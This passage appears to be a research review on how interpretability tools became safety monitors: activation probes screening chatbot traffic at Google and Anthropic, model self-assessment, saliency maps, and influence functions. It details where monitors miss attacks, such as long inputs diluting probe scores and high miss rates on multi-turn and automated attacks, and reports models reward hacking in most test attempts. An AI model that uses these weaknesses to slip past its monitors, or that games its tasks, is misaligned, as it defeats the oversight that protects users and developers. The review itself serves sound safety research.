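False alarms are tolerable if a second, more careful check reviews the flagged conversations. Alex McKenzie and colleagues proposed using probes as the first filter in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (June 2025). They trained the probes on synthetic conversations to recognise exchanges that could lead to serious harm. On realistic data, the probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models, with roughly a millionth of the computation. Anthropic tested a similar arrangement in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation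 Re-use* (2025). According to Kramár and colleagues, the combination kept most of the larger classifier's accuracy and used little more computation than the probe alone.

The first safety demonstration is best dated to December 2022, six years and two months after the finding. One could argue for April 2024 instead, because the 2022 study by Burns and colleagues used ordinary test questions and included no dangerous models.

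### Why Google's probes missed long inputs

Having a second, comparably capable language model read every message could double the cost of running a chatbot. Kramár and colleagues therefore tried using probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyber-attacks. These requests are hard to classify because they resemble questions from people defending their own systems.

A probe gives each token (a word or word fragment) a score, and the monitor has to combine these scores into one verdict. The obvious way is to average them and raise an alarm if the result is above zero. If a harmful request takes up 200 tokens that score +3 each, and all other tokens score −1, the average for a 250-token message is 2.2, so the monitor raises an alarm. If the same request comes with 900,000 tokens of harmless code, the average is about −0.999, and the monitor misses it.

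The averaging probe missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones. This was a practical problem because Gemini accepts inputs of around a million tokens.

Taking the highest score avoids the dilution but creates many more chances for a false alarm. If each harmless passage had a one-in-a-million chance of triggering the monitor, an input containing 900,000 of them would trigger it about 59% of the time. One probe that relied on the highest-scoring tokens caught every long attack in the test but also flagged 82% of long, ordinary inputs.

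The design that Kramár and colleagues selected combines the two approaches. A small network first transforms each token's activations, and the probe then computes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens:

(α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + α₁₀v₁₀) / (α₁ + α₂ + … + α₁₀)

Each v is a token's score, and each α is the weight the probe has learned to give that token. The probe takes a weighted average of the scores in a moving window, and its final output depends on the highest average. Ten tokens of harmful text therefore count in full however much text surrounds them, while averaging usually dilutes the score of a single odd token. McKenzie and colleagues had already used this method without the learned weights, which the Google team added.

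| Monitor | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary inputs | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
| Learned weights over the whole input | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Same, trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Selected probe, ten-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
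| Gemini 2.5 Flash as the monitor | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The overall error covers nine test sets, including short messages and conversations of several turns. It counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, which is partly why a probe that misses nearly every long attack can score 6.18%. The running average in the second row comes from Anthropic's 2025 study. Half its weight is on the latest token and half on all earlier tokens combined, so it detects short harmful passages, but it raised far too many false alarms on Google's data.

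Training on long inputs worked slightly better than the new design but cost 22 times as much. The activations for million-token inputs did not fit in the memory of Google's chips, so engineers had to keep moving data in and out. The selected probe was trained only on short messages. Another AI system ran an automated search for probe designs and found one that did about equally well.

In Kramár and colleagues' results table, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro both have lower overall errors than any probe, so the table does not support their claim that one of their probes outperforms all the language models they tested. The best probes do beat the smallest model, Flash Lite, and they cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language models. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns, compared with 14% for Flash. In an automated test where another model played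 the attacker, the probe missed 42% of attacks and Flash missed 21%.

The researchers combined the two monitors by giving the probe two thresholds. The probe accepts messages that score below the lower one, flags those that score above the upper one and passes the rest to Flash, a language model. Sending 8% of messages to Flash gave a lower error than either monitor achieved alone. The researchers also report beating Flash at roughly one-fiftieth of its running cost. The margins of error are wide and mostly overlap, so the evidence for the saving is stronger than the evidence for the gain in accuracy.

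All these error rates come from test sets. Google says the work "informed" its live probes, without specifying how closely they resemble the tested ones.

### Where Anthropic's forty-fold saving comes from

The Gemini study covered only users' messages. Cunningham and colleagues also needed to monitor Claude's replies while Claude was still writing them. This complicates training because each label applies to a complete exchange, but the probe has to give a score after every token. If a harmful reply begins with several innocent sentences, ordinary training would teach the probe to flag those sentences too.

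Their solution gives most weight to the tokens that the probe most confidently rates as harmful. Each token's share of the training error is proportional to e^z, where z is the probe's total for that token, averaged over the latest 16 tokens. For three positions with totals of −2, 0 and 3, the shares are about 1%, 5% and 95%. In a harmful exchange, the innocent opening therefore barely counts, and the probe can keep rating it as harmless. In a harmless exchange, a token that the probe confidently rates as harmful gets nearly all the weight, so training strongly discourages false alarms.

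The probe reads activations from every layer of the model, which worked better than using only some layers. It let through about 1.4% of attacks when tested on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to jailbreak the system. That rate was nearly as good as that of a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions.

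In the full system, the probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the Haiku classifier. The final score is a weighted average, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier. Averaging helps because the two tend to make different mistakes. On the test data, they agreed less than two separate language-model classifiers did.

A probe needs far less computation than a separate language model used as a classifier. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the difference for Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, assuming it has 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. A probe on all of these activations needs one multiplication and one addition for each, or 2 × 46 × 4,096, about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

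The whole system cannot save that much, because some exchanges still go to the expensive classifier. Its cost is roughly

cost of the probe + share passed on × cost of the classifier

Suppose running the Haiku classifier on all traffic would take 1 unit of compute. Anthropic's previous two-stage design first ran a smaller language model on everything, which took about a third of a unit, and passed about 10% of traffic to the classifier, for a total of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The probe uses almost no compute and passed on 5.5%, for a total of about 0.055. The previous design therefore used nearly eight times as much compute, which matches the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

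They highlight a forty-fold saving, but that figure depends on what is being compared. The table shows all four systems they tested, with the previous generation's cost set at 100.

| System | Relative cost | Refusals on live traffic | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| One classifier reading request and reply together | 150 | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
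| Two language models in stages | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The forty-fold reduction in compute is relative to the second system, which Anthropic built during the same project. That system used half again as much compute as its predecessor, so the reduction from the previous generation is smaller, though still about 29-fold. If the previous generation added the 23.7% compute overhead that Sharma and colleagues measured for their classifiers, the new system would add less than 1%.

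Most of the fall in refusals came from changes made before the probe was added. Cunningham and colleagues compare their system's refusal rate of 0.05%, or one message in 2,000, with the 0.38% in Sharma and colleagues' paper. But the single classifier and the two-stage design, neither of which uses a probe, refused even fewer messages, about 0.04%. The probe's benefit was that it reduced the computation needed.

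There is less evidence on security. People spent about 1,700 hours attacking the final system, in 198,000 attempts, and found one serious weakness. The single classifier had two in 226,000 attempts. With counts this small, one more or one fewer discovery would change which system looks more secure. Nobody found a jailbreak that got the final system to answer all eight test questions in detail, which is reassuring, but the same was true of the two-stage design in the same test programme.

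### When did use begin?

Google's paper of January 2026 appears to be the first public record of a developer relying on probes to protect its own chatbot. Measured to that date, the lag from analysis to live monitoring was nine years and three months. The first safety demonstration came about two-thirds of the way through that period, and the other three years went into making probes reliable and persuading a developer to run them.

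Anthropic's paper came out in the same month, but it is weaker evidence of use. The 0.05% figure comes from a shadow deployment between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. Systems in shadow deployment normally score real messages without acting on them. Cunningham and colleagues also write that the system "is used to guard" Claude Sonnet 4.5, which might describe live protection or the set-up for their tests. If the system was live, probes were already in routine use by January 2026, and two organisations had documented using them.

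The later, more conservative date for routine use is 29 October 2026, when OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* described activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring.

Researchers are also applying probes to new targets, including reward hacking, where a model gets a high score on a task through a shortcut such as copying the answer or exploiting a bug in the marking. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (September 2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking from a model's activations. The company tested three leading open models on three sets of tasks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts. Its researchers began with simple, artificial examples of code and subtracted the average activations for normal behaviour from those for cheating, much as Anthropic had done for sleeper agents.

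According to Goodfire, the probes caught cases that a language model missed when it read the tested model's written reasoning. That would be an advantage over cheaper ways of checking text. But Goodfire sells software for language models, so it has a commercial interest in the result. It also presents monitoring whole training runs as a hope for the future. The work extends what probes can do but does not add another documented user.

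### A rival that needs no probe

Anthropic has found another way to avoid running a second model on every conversation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has Claude assess each conversation immediately after it replies. A short hidden instruction prompts the model to output whether the request might be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should review it. The system reuses the intermediate results from processing the conversation, so it only has to process the instruction and generate a few tokens. This adds less than 2% to the computation, according to a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026).

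On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another AI system, which also makes mistakes. They cannot be compared with the miss rates for Google's or Anthropic's probes, which come from different tests.

Self-assessment has an advantage over probes when nobody has anticipated the type of misuse, because a probe learns from labelled examples of particular harms. 凤凰网 reports that when Anthropic removed all examples of cyber-attacks or fraud from the training data for self-assessment, detection of the missing category hardly fell. Self-assessment has been in use since June 2026, and Zhang and colleagues credit it with exposing large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

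Probes can stop a reply halfway through, while self-assessment starts only when the reply is complete. Blocking on the basis of self-assessment also worked poorly in Anthropic's tests, reducing attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, according to 凤凰网. For now, Anthropic instead uses self-assessment for later review, grouping its flags by customer each night and sending the worst cases to staff. Zhang and colleagues present the method as one more layer of defence.

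For reviewing conversations afterwards, though, an alternative to a probe is to have a model monitor its own behaviour, which costs little and works better as models improve. 凤凰网 reports that, at the same false-alarm rate, the smallest of four models caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%. The method would have been of little use with the weaker models available when researchers first applied probes to safety. The earliest work on it that Zhang and colleagues cite dates from October 2023, so it reached live use in less than three years.

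## Did saliency maps ever become a dependable safety tool?

Saliency maps became popular before anyone had tested them properly. Researchers have used them to catch several faulty models. But nearly thirteen years after the finding, no public record clearly shows a developer relying on a saliency map to protect a real system or to decide whether to release it.

### Which pixels matter?

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus investigated why image networks worked so well. They covered part of a picture with a grey square, recorded the probability the network assigned to the correct label, and repeated this with the square in different positions. When the square hid a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply. Plotting the probability for every position gives a map of the regions the network depends on.

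Zeiler and Fergus also worked backwards from individual activations to the patterns in the picture that caused them. In AlexNet, this revealed first-layer filters that picked up very fine and very coarse detail but little in between, and distortions in the second layer. They fixed both problems with smaller filters that moved across the picture in smaller steps. The right label was missing from the new network's five best guesses for 16.5% of pictures, compared with 18.2% for AlexNet.

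The grey square requires a separate run of the network for every position. A month later, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, produced a map from a single gradient calculation. Close to a given picture I₀, the network's score S for a class is roughly a weighted sum of the pixel values:

S(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w is the gradient of S with respect to I at I₀

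Colour pictures have three numbers per pixel, so Simonyan and colleagues used the largest absolute value among the three gradients. A pixel with gradients of 0.02, −0.05 and 0.01 gets a saliency of 0.05. For text, the calculation uses the list of numbers that represents each word. The fast gradient sign method uses almost the same gradient to attack a picture.

Simonyan and colleagues used their maps to locate objects in a public contest. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with the winner's 29.9%, but they had not trained their model on any examples of object locations. Both 2013 papers therefore had a practical use, which stretches the definition of an exploratory finding. Neither use was protective, so saliency maps still qualify on the same terms as adversarial examples. The finding date is December 2013, when the gradient version appeared. Counting from the grey-square version would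 make the date a month earlier, and Simonyan and colleagues mention a similar technique from 2010 for another kind of classifier.

*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced what became one of the most popular variants. It uses the gradient with respect to the activations of the last convolutional layer, which still contain information about where things are in the picture. The maps are coarse, but they helped untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one.

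### Sharing out the credit

A plain gradient can miss an input that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the map gives the input no credit, even though it is responsible for the whole output. Their method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral input x′, such as a black picture, to the real input x:

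credit for input i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Suppose the function is f(x, y) = xy, the neutral input is (0, 0) and the real input is (2, 3). At a fraction α of the way along the straight line between them, x is 2α and y is 3α. The gradient with respect to x is y, or 3α, which averages 1.5 over the line. Since x changes by 2, it gets a credit of 2 × 1.5 = 3. The gradient with respect to y is x, or 2α, which averages 1, so y gets 3 × 1 = 3. The credits add up to 6, which is f(2, 3). Multiplying each input by its gradient at (2, 3) would instead give 6 to each, or 12 in total.

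Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the credits always add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the actual input and at the neutral input. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough to approximate the credits well. But the credits depend on the choice of neutral input. If it is (1, 1), x gets a credit of 2 and y gets 3.

The method helped Sundararajan and colleagues find a bug in a network that predicted whether molecules would act on a biological target. Several atoms in one molecule received identical credit even though they were bonded to different atoms, which the researchers traced to a flaw in the network's design. They also acknowledged that the method does not show how inputs interact, so credits of 3 and 3 do not reveal that f multiplies its inputs.

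### Horses, hospital markings and other shortcuts

A model can get high test scores by relying on something irrelevant that often accompanies the right answer. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined a classifier that did very well on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Saliency maps showed that it often recognised horses by a source tag in the corner, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

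They also wrote software that groups similar maps, and found that a neural network was recognising aeroplanes partly by the padding around the edges of the pictures. Nobody had noticed this when inspecting the maps by eye. A map of a single test image may be enough to expose a shortcut like the source tag in a corner, as *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues, but the aeroplane case needed a comparison of many maps.

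These maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through the layers to divide the output score among the inputs. For many networks, one version is equivalent to multiplying each input by its gradient, so it belongs to the same family. However, the classifier that relied on source tags was not a neural network.

Bach, Montavon and colleagues had already used such maps in *Analyzing Classifiers* (December 2015) to look for flaws and biases in the same collection. If that counts as the first safety demonstration, it came two years after the finding. But a medical case is more convincing, because mistaking a car for a horse in a benchmark puts no one at risk.

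In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays, as earlier teams had. The X-rays of infected patients came from different sources than the others, so the networks could use any systematic difference between the sources to predict infection. The networks lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Saliency maps made with an extension of integrated gradients sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also arrows, the edges of the picture and the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. DeGrave and colleagues cite a similar problem in pneumonia networks, which Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested on X-rays from three hospital systems in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*.

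DeGrave and colleagues then tested what the maps suggested by swapping the side markers between an infected patient's X-ray and an uninfected patient's. The network's estimated odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the infected patient and rose by a factor of about a million for the uninfected one. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, none had a larger effect on the infected patient's X-ray, and only four did on the uninfected patient's.

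This is the clearest early safety demonstration of the gradient method, and it came almost seven years after the finding. Testing on data from other hospitals had already shown that something was wrong, and the maps helped to explain what. DeGrave and colleagues warn that such tests can miss shortcuts that work in every hospital, and they want developers to use explanation methods before deploying any model clinically.

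### Scrambling the network

Saliency maps tend to look plausible, which makes a bad one hard to spot. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues devised two tests. In one, they replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back. In the other, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. A map that explains what a network has learned should change a lot in both cases.

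Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test, but guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values as it works back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed however many layers the researchers scrambled, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training. Integrated gradients had mixed results. The outline of a bird was still visible after several rounds of scrambling, but the pattern of positive and negative credits no longer matched the original.

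Some saliency methods failed the sanity checks, but the original one passed. Passing shows only that the map depends on the network's weights and training, so the map could still be misleading.

Whether guided backpropagation passes a sanity check may also depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) tested networks trained to label only one of several objects in each image. Plain and guided maps both highlighted the right object and looked different from the maps of an untrained network, so this evidence gave no reason to prefer either. The researchers also acknowledged that, in general, nobody knows what the correct map looks like.

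### Finding a fault nobody has described

The horse and X-ray cases show that saliency maps can expose a shortcut, but a safety inspector also needs to know how often the maps mislead. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts so that they would know the right answer, adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class of training pictures. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to pictures from other classes changed the model's answer more than 85% of the time.

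When a faulty model is given a tagged picture, the ideal saliency map highlights only the tag. The researchers measured how closely the real maps resembled this ideal, on a scale where identical images score 1 and unrelated images score close to 0. They made the same comparison for models without the fault, which ignored the tag.

| Task | Method | Faulty model | Sound model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age from hand X-rays | Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
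| Bone age from hand X-rays | Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Arthritis from knee X-rays | Plain gradient | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Arthritis from knee X-rays | Integrated gradients | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Dog breeds | Plain gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Dog breeds | Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |

The faulty models score reasonably well, so the maps do highlight a tag that the model relies on, but they highlight it almost as much when the model ignores it. For dog breeds, the plain gradient highlighted the tag more strongly in the sound model than in the faulty one. An inspector who trusted these maps would reject good models as well as bad ones. The maps did even worse with the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

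An inspector who doesn't know about the tag may see only pictures without it. On such pictures, the maps of faulty and sound models had a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42 for the two methods in the table. That is fairly low, so the maps did differ, but an inspector normally has only one model and nothing to compare it with.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Without explanations, the median rating for the faulty model was 4. With SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many noisy copies of a picture, it was 3, whether or not participants had been warned about possible shortcuts. The maps may have made people more cautious, but a 3 is far from a rejection. The median fell to 2 only among people who had been warned and had a different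 tool, which tests for concepts chosen in advance.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this. It proposes a measure that can compare any type of explanation, and concludes that some of them may detect unknown shortcuts. The inspector still has to choose a method that works for the case at hand.

### Two models with the same map

Better software cannot remove every ambiguity. For example, going from (0, 0) to (2, 3), integrated gradients give x and y a credit of 3 each for both xy and g(x, y) = 4x − 1.25x² + y. But if x rises from 2 to 2.1 with y still at 3, xy rises from 6 to 6.3, while g falls from 6 to about 5.89. Someone who had only the credits could not tell whether raising x would increase or decrease the output.

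*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), by Bilodeau and colleagues, proves a general limit on attribution methods that meet two conditions. The credits assigned to the input features must add up to the change in the model's output, and the credits for a weighted sum of two models must equal the same weighted sum of each model's credits. Integrated gradients meet both conditions. For any set of credits, there are models that respond to an input in opposite ways and still receive those credits, so a test based on the credits alone can do no better than random guessing at telling which way a model responds.

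The theorem applies only when the possible models include quite complicated functions. It does not cover plain gradients, which correctly describe a model's response to tiny changes but may be wrong about larger ones. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) criticises Bilodeau and colleagues for offering no clear way forward, although its own negative result is bleaker, because it applies even to very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs. The paper also proves a positive result for methods that credit groups of inputs. In the xy example, such a method could credit the pair with 6 without dividing it.

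A more direct remedy is to change the input and run the model again, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the side markers. That would immediately distinguish xy from g. The map is still useful for deciding which of many possible changes to try first.

### Radiologists adopted the maps first

Many medical imaging studies used saliency maps between 2017 and 2019 to justify a model's predictions or show where an abnormality was. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) cites several of them and notes that the sanity checks had cast doubt on the maps' validity.

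Arun and colleagues ran more thorough tests in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), using eight methods on two sets of images. They checked whether the maps found the abnormality, changed when the network's weights were randomized, and stayed similar when a comparable network did the same task. Every method failed at least one test. Five of the eight failed the random-weights test on one set of images, and two failed it on the other. All eight were worse at finding abnormalities than networks trained to do this, which Arun and colleagues recommended using instead.

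*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), by Saporta and colleagues, compared seven methods with radiologists on ten conditions. All seven did worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind when the abnormality was small or had a complex shape, and did better when the model was more confident. Doctors would therefore get the least reliable maps in difficult cases, where they most need help. Ridley reports in *Solving the 'black box'* that the researchers did not consider the maps reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions.

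These comparisons with radiologists have a weakness that Sundararajan and colleagues had pointed out in 2017. If a map misses a tumour, the map may be wrong, or it may correctly show that the model relied on something else, which an inspector would want to know. The comparison cannot distinguish between these two cases. The random-weights test does not have this problem.

Saliency maps can also fail to reveal tampering. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues altered X-rays so that a commercial prototype's performance fell by 8.6% while its saliency maps stayed the same. Experts correctly identified the altered X-rays less than 44.8% of the time.

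### Does any use qualify?

The closest thing to a record of anyone relying on saliency maps is a sentence in a 2022 Harvard press release, reproduced in ScienceBlog's *Common approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time*. It states that clinical practices already use the maps for quality assurance. This is probably true, but the sentence names no practice or product and describes no decision that depended on a map. The release also reported that the maps did worse than radiologists.

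Later candidates are more specific but still fall short. *"KAIZEN" method realizing implementation of deep-learning models for COVID-19 CT diagnosis* (2024) describes models intended for real hospitals and uses Simonyan and colleagues' method to check that they responded to signs of disease. This check during development does not show that a hospital or developer relied on the maps in live use. *Development and validation of a deep learning model* (2024) concerns X-ray screening for tuberculosis among immigrants and refugees bound for the United States. The researchers looked at a small selection of heatmaps and called this step "primarily exploratory".

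Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows continued interest in saliency maps but no clear reliance on them by a medical-device maker or regulator. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* (2026) describes Grad-CAM and related methods as widely used because they are simple and practical. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (2025), a radiologist judged that only 37 of 150 maps from an ordinary network for three-dimensional scans highlighted the slice containing the abnormality, and that none accurately marked its core. The researchers were promoting a rival method, but the radiologist did not know which method had produced each map.

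In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* (2026), surgeons also gave saliency maps the lowest average score of the explanation techniques tested. One surgeon complained that the map showed where the system was looking but not how confident it was. Some felt the maps concentrated on the obvious anatomy and neglected the neighbouring areas, where a mistake is most dangerous.

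Saliency maps have therefore been demonstrated on a safety problem, but no documented use meets the definition. Their lag began in December 2013 and has not ended. Hospitals or companies have quite likely used the maps without reporting it, because they are easy to produce.

### Do attribution graphs count?

Researchers have since extended attribution to the internal workings of language models. *Circuit Tracing* (2025), from Anthropic, describes attribution graphs, which trace how a model gets from a prompt to its next word. The researchers first train a substitute for parts of the model, made of components that are easier to interpret. The graph shows which components were active and how much each contributed to the others and to the output. A saliency map, by comparison, links the output directly to the input without showing the steps between.

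In February 2026, Anthropic reported in the system card released with Claude Opus 4.6 that it had "experimented with" attribution graphs while checking the model for harmful tendencies. Experimenting with a method during an assessment falls short of relying on it, and the card does not link any graph to the decision to release the model. If the experiment were still counted as documented use of saliency maps, the lag would be twelve years and two months.

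Attribution graphs are also only loosely descended from saliency maps. Both aim to divide credit for an output, but attribution graphs depend on the trained substitute, which came from separate research on the components inside language models. If a developer one day bases a release decision on an attribution graph, that would count as a separate entry in this report, with its lag measured from 2025.

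## What have influence functions become useful for, and after how long?

Researchers use influence functions to find which training examples contributed to a model's behaviour, and have used them to filter harmful examples out of small training sets. But nine years and nine months after researchers began applying the method to neural networks, no developer appears to have publicly reported relying on it for a released model.

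An influence function traces a model's output to training examples by estimating how the output would change if an example were removed or given more weight. A saliency map instead divides the credit for an output among the parts of the input.

### From outliers to neural networks

Statisticians developed influence functions to measure how much one unusual observation can distort a result. Frank Hampel published "The influence curve and its role in robust estimation" in 1974, and Dennis Cook and Sanford Weisberg extended the approach to regression in the early 1980s.

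*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought the method to neural networks in March 2017. Koh and Liang wanted to explain where a model's predictions came from, and they also used the method to find errors in datasets. Cleaning data is a practical use, so the paper fits the definition of an exploratory finding only loosely, much as the first saliency maps did. It had no protective use, and one of its demonstrations was an attack in which invisible changes to training images made a network misclassify test images. The finding date is therefore March 2017. Counting from Hampel would add about 43 years.

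### Taking 10 out of {1, 2, 3, 10}

For example, a model could be a single number, θ, fitted to the training examples 1, 2, 3 and 10. If the error on each example z is ½(z − θ)², the average error is lowest when θ is the mean, 4. Retraining without the 10 would change θ to 2, the mean of 1, 2 and 3.

An influence function estimates this change without retraining. At θ = 4, the gradient of the error on the 10 is −(10 − 4) = −6, so raising θ would reduce that error. The calculation also uses the curvature of the average error, which is the rate at which its gradient changes with θ and equals 1 here. Increasing the weight of the 10 by a small amount ε would raise θ by about (6 ÷ 1) × ε. Removing one of four examples corresponds to ε = −1/4, so the estimated change is −1.5, which would lower θ from 4 to 2.5.

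The estimate is too high because the formula extends a straight line from a tiny change, and deleting a quarter of the data is a large change. For the mean of n numbers, the estimated change from deleting one number is (n − 1)/n of the true change, which is 75% with four numbers and 99.9% with a thousand.

People usually want to know how a training example affected the model's performance on a particular test example. The full formula is

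influence = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(train)

- ∇L(train) is the gradient of the error on the training example, with one entry for each of the model's weights. Training moves the weights against this gradient, which is why the formula has a minus sign.
- H, the Hessian, is a table of curvatures with a row and a column for every weight. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, shrinks the movement in directions where the rest of the training data holds the weights firmly in place.
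- ∇L(test) gives the response of the test error to a change in each weight. The ᵀ means that we multiply matching entries and add up the results.

Suppose the test example is 5. Its gradient at θ = 4 is −1, so the influence of the 10 is −(−1) × 1 × (−6) = −6. The negative sign means that giving the 10 more weight would lower the test error. Removing it should raise that error by 6 × 1/4 = 1.5, from 0.5 to 2. The error actually rises to 4.5, so the estimate has the right sign but is less than half of the actual increase.

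Koh and Liang used a simple classifier that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s to show why the curvature matters. When they left out the curvature term, H⁻¹, every 7 in the training data appeared to help the classifier recognise a test image of a 7. But many of the harmful training images were also 7s, which looked different enough from the test image to make the classifier less confident.

### Too expensive, and unreliable in deep networks

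A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries, which takes far too much computation to invert. Koh and Liang avoided writing out the Hessian by using methods that only need to multiply it by a list of numbers. Each multiplication takes about as long as calculating a gradient.

One of these methods approaches the answer in steps. To divide 1 by a curvature of 0.5, it starts with 1, then repeatedly halves the current value and adds 1. This gives 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, which get closer to the right answer, 2. With a curvature of 0.01, it needs about 460 steps to come within 1% of the answer. Large networks often require thousands of steps.

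Accuracy was the other obstacle. Koh and Liang's estimates had closely matched actual retraining on handwritten digits, but their neural network had only about 2,600 weights. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tried a wider range of networks and compared how influence functions and retraining ranked the training examples. They measured agreement between the rankings as a correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

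On a small set of flower measurements, the correlation between influence estimates and the actual effects of retraining was 0.97 for a network trained with a penalty on large weights and 0.51 for one trained without it. Widening a network from 8 units to 50 reduced the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also made the estimates worse. The researchers calculated the Hessian exactly for these small networks, so the errors did not come from approximating it. On ImageNet, even retraining gave noisy results, so there was no reliable standard for judging the estimates.

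### An accurate answer to a different question

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, separated the mismatch into five parts. Three reflect differences between what influence functions estimate and what happens in retraining:

- A network retrained from scratch may settle on quite different weights that fit the data equally well, whereas an influence function describes a small move away from the existing weights.
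- Researchers usually add a constant to the curvatures so that they can invert H, which keeps the estimated weights even closer to the existing ones.
- Developers usually stop training before the error reaches its minimum, so retraining also includes the effect of training for longer.

The remaining two parts are the straight-line approximation and the inexact calculation of H⁻¹. For most of the networks that Bae and colleagues tested, these two were at most a tenth as large as the differences in the list. Unlike those networks, the example with four numbers gets all of its error from the straight-line approximation, because it has only one best answer, the model reaches it, and we know the curvature exactly.

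In a deep network, an influence function mainly estimates how the existing model would change if it no longer had to fit one example but kept its other predictions much the same. Bae and colleagues found that influence functions estimate this change well, and it is a good enough measure for finding mislabelled examples. But a developer who discovers a dangerous behaviour wants to know whether a model trained without certain data would still have it. The developer can use influence functions to identify suspect data, but has to retrain the model to find out.

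### Reaching 52 billion weights

Until 2023, the largest networks on which anyone had used influence functions were image models with 300 million weights. Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied them to language models with up to 52 billion weights in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (August 2023). The largest model's full Hessian would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries.

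Grosse and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, made the calculation practical with an approximation called EK-FAC. It treats the layers as independent, which splits the Hessian into one block per layer. It also assumes that the activations entering a layer are unrelated to the gradients at its outputs, so two much smaller tables can replace each block. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the block has a trillion entries and the two tables have a million each. A computer can invert tables of that size, and has to do so only once. Because the assumption about activations and gradients is only roughly true, a final step measures the curvatures again, one per weight.

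This was orders of magnitude faster than the step-by-step method and about as accurate, but the researchers measured accuracy against the quantity that Bae and colleagues had identified. They did not test whether retraining would produce the same result.

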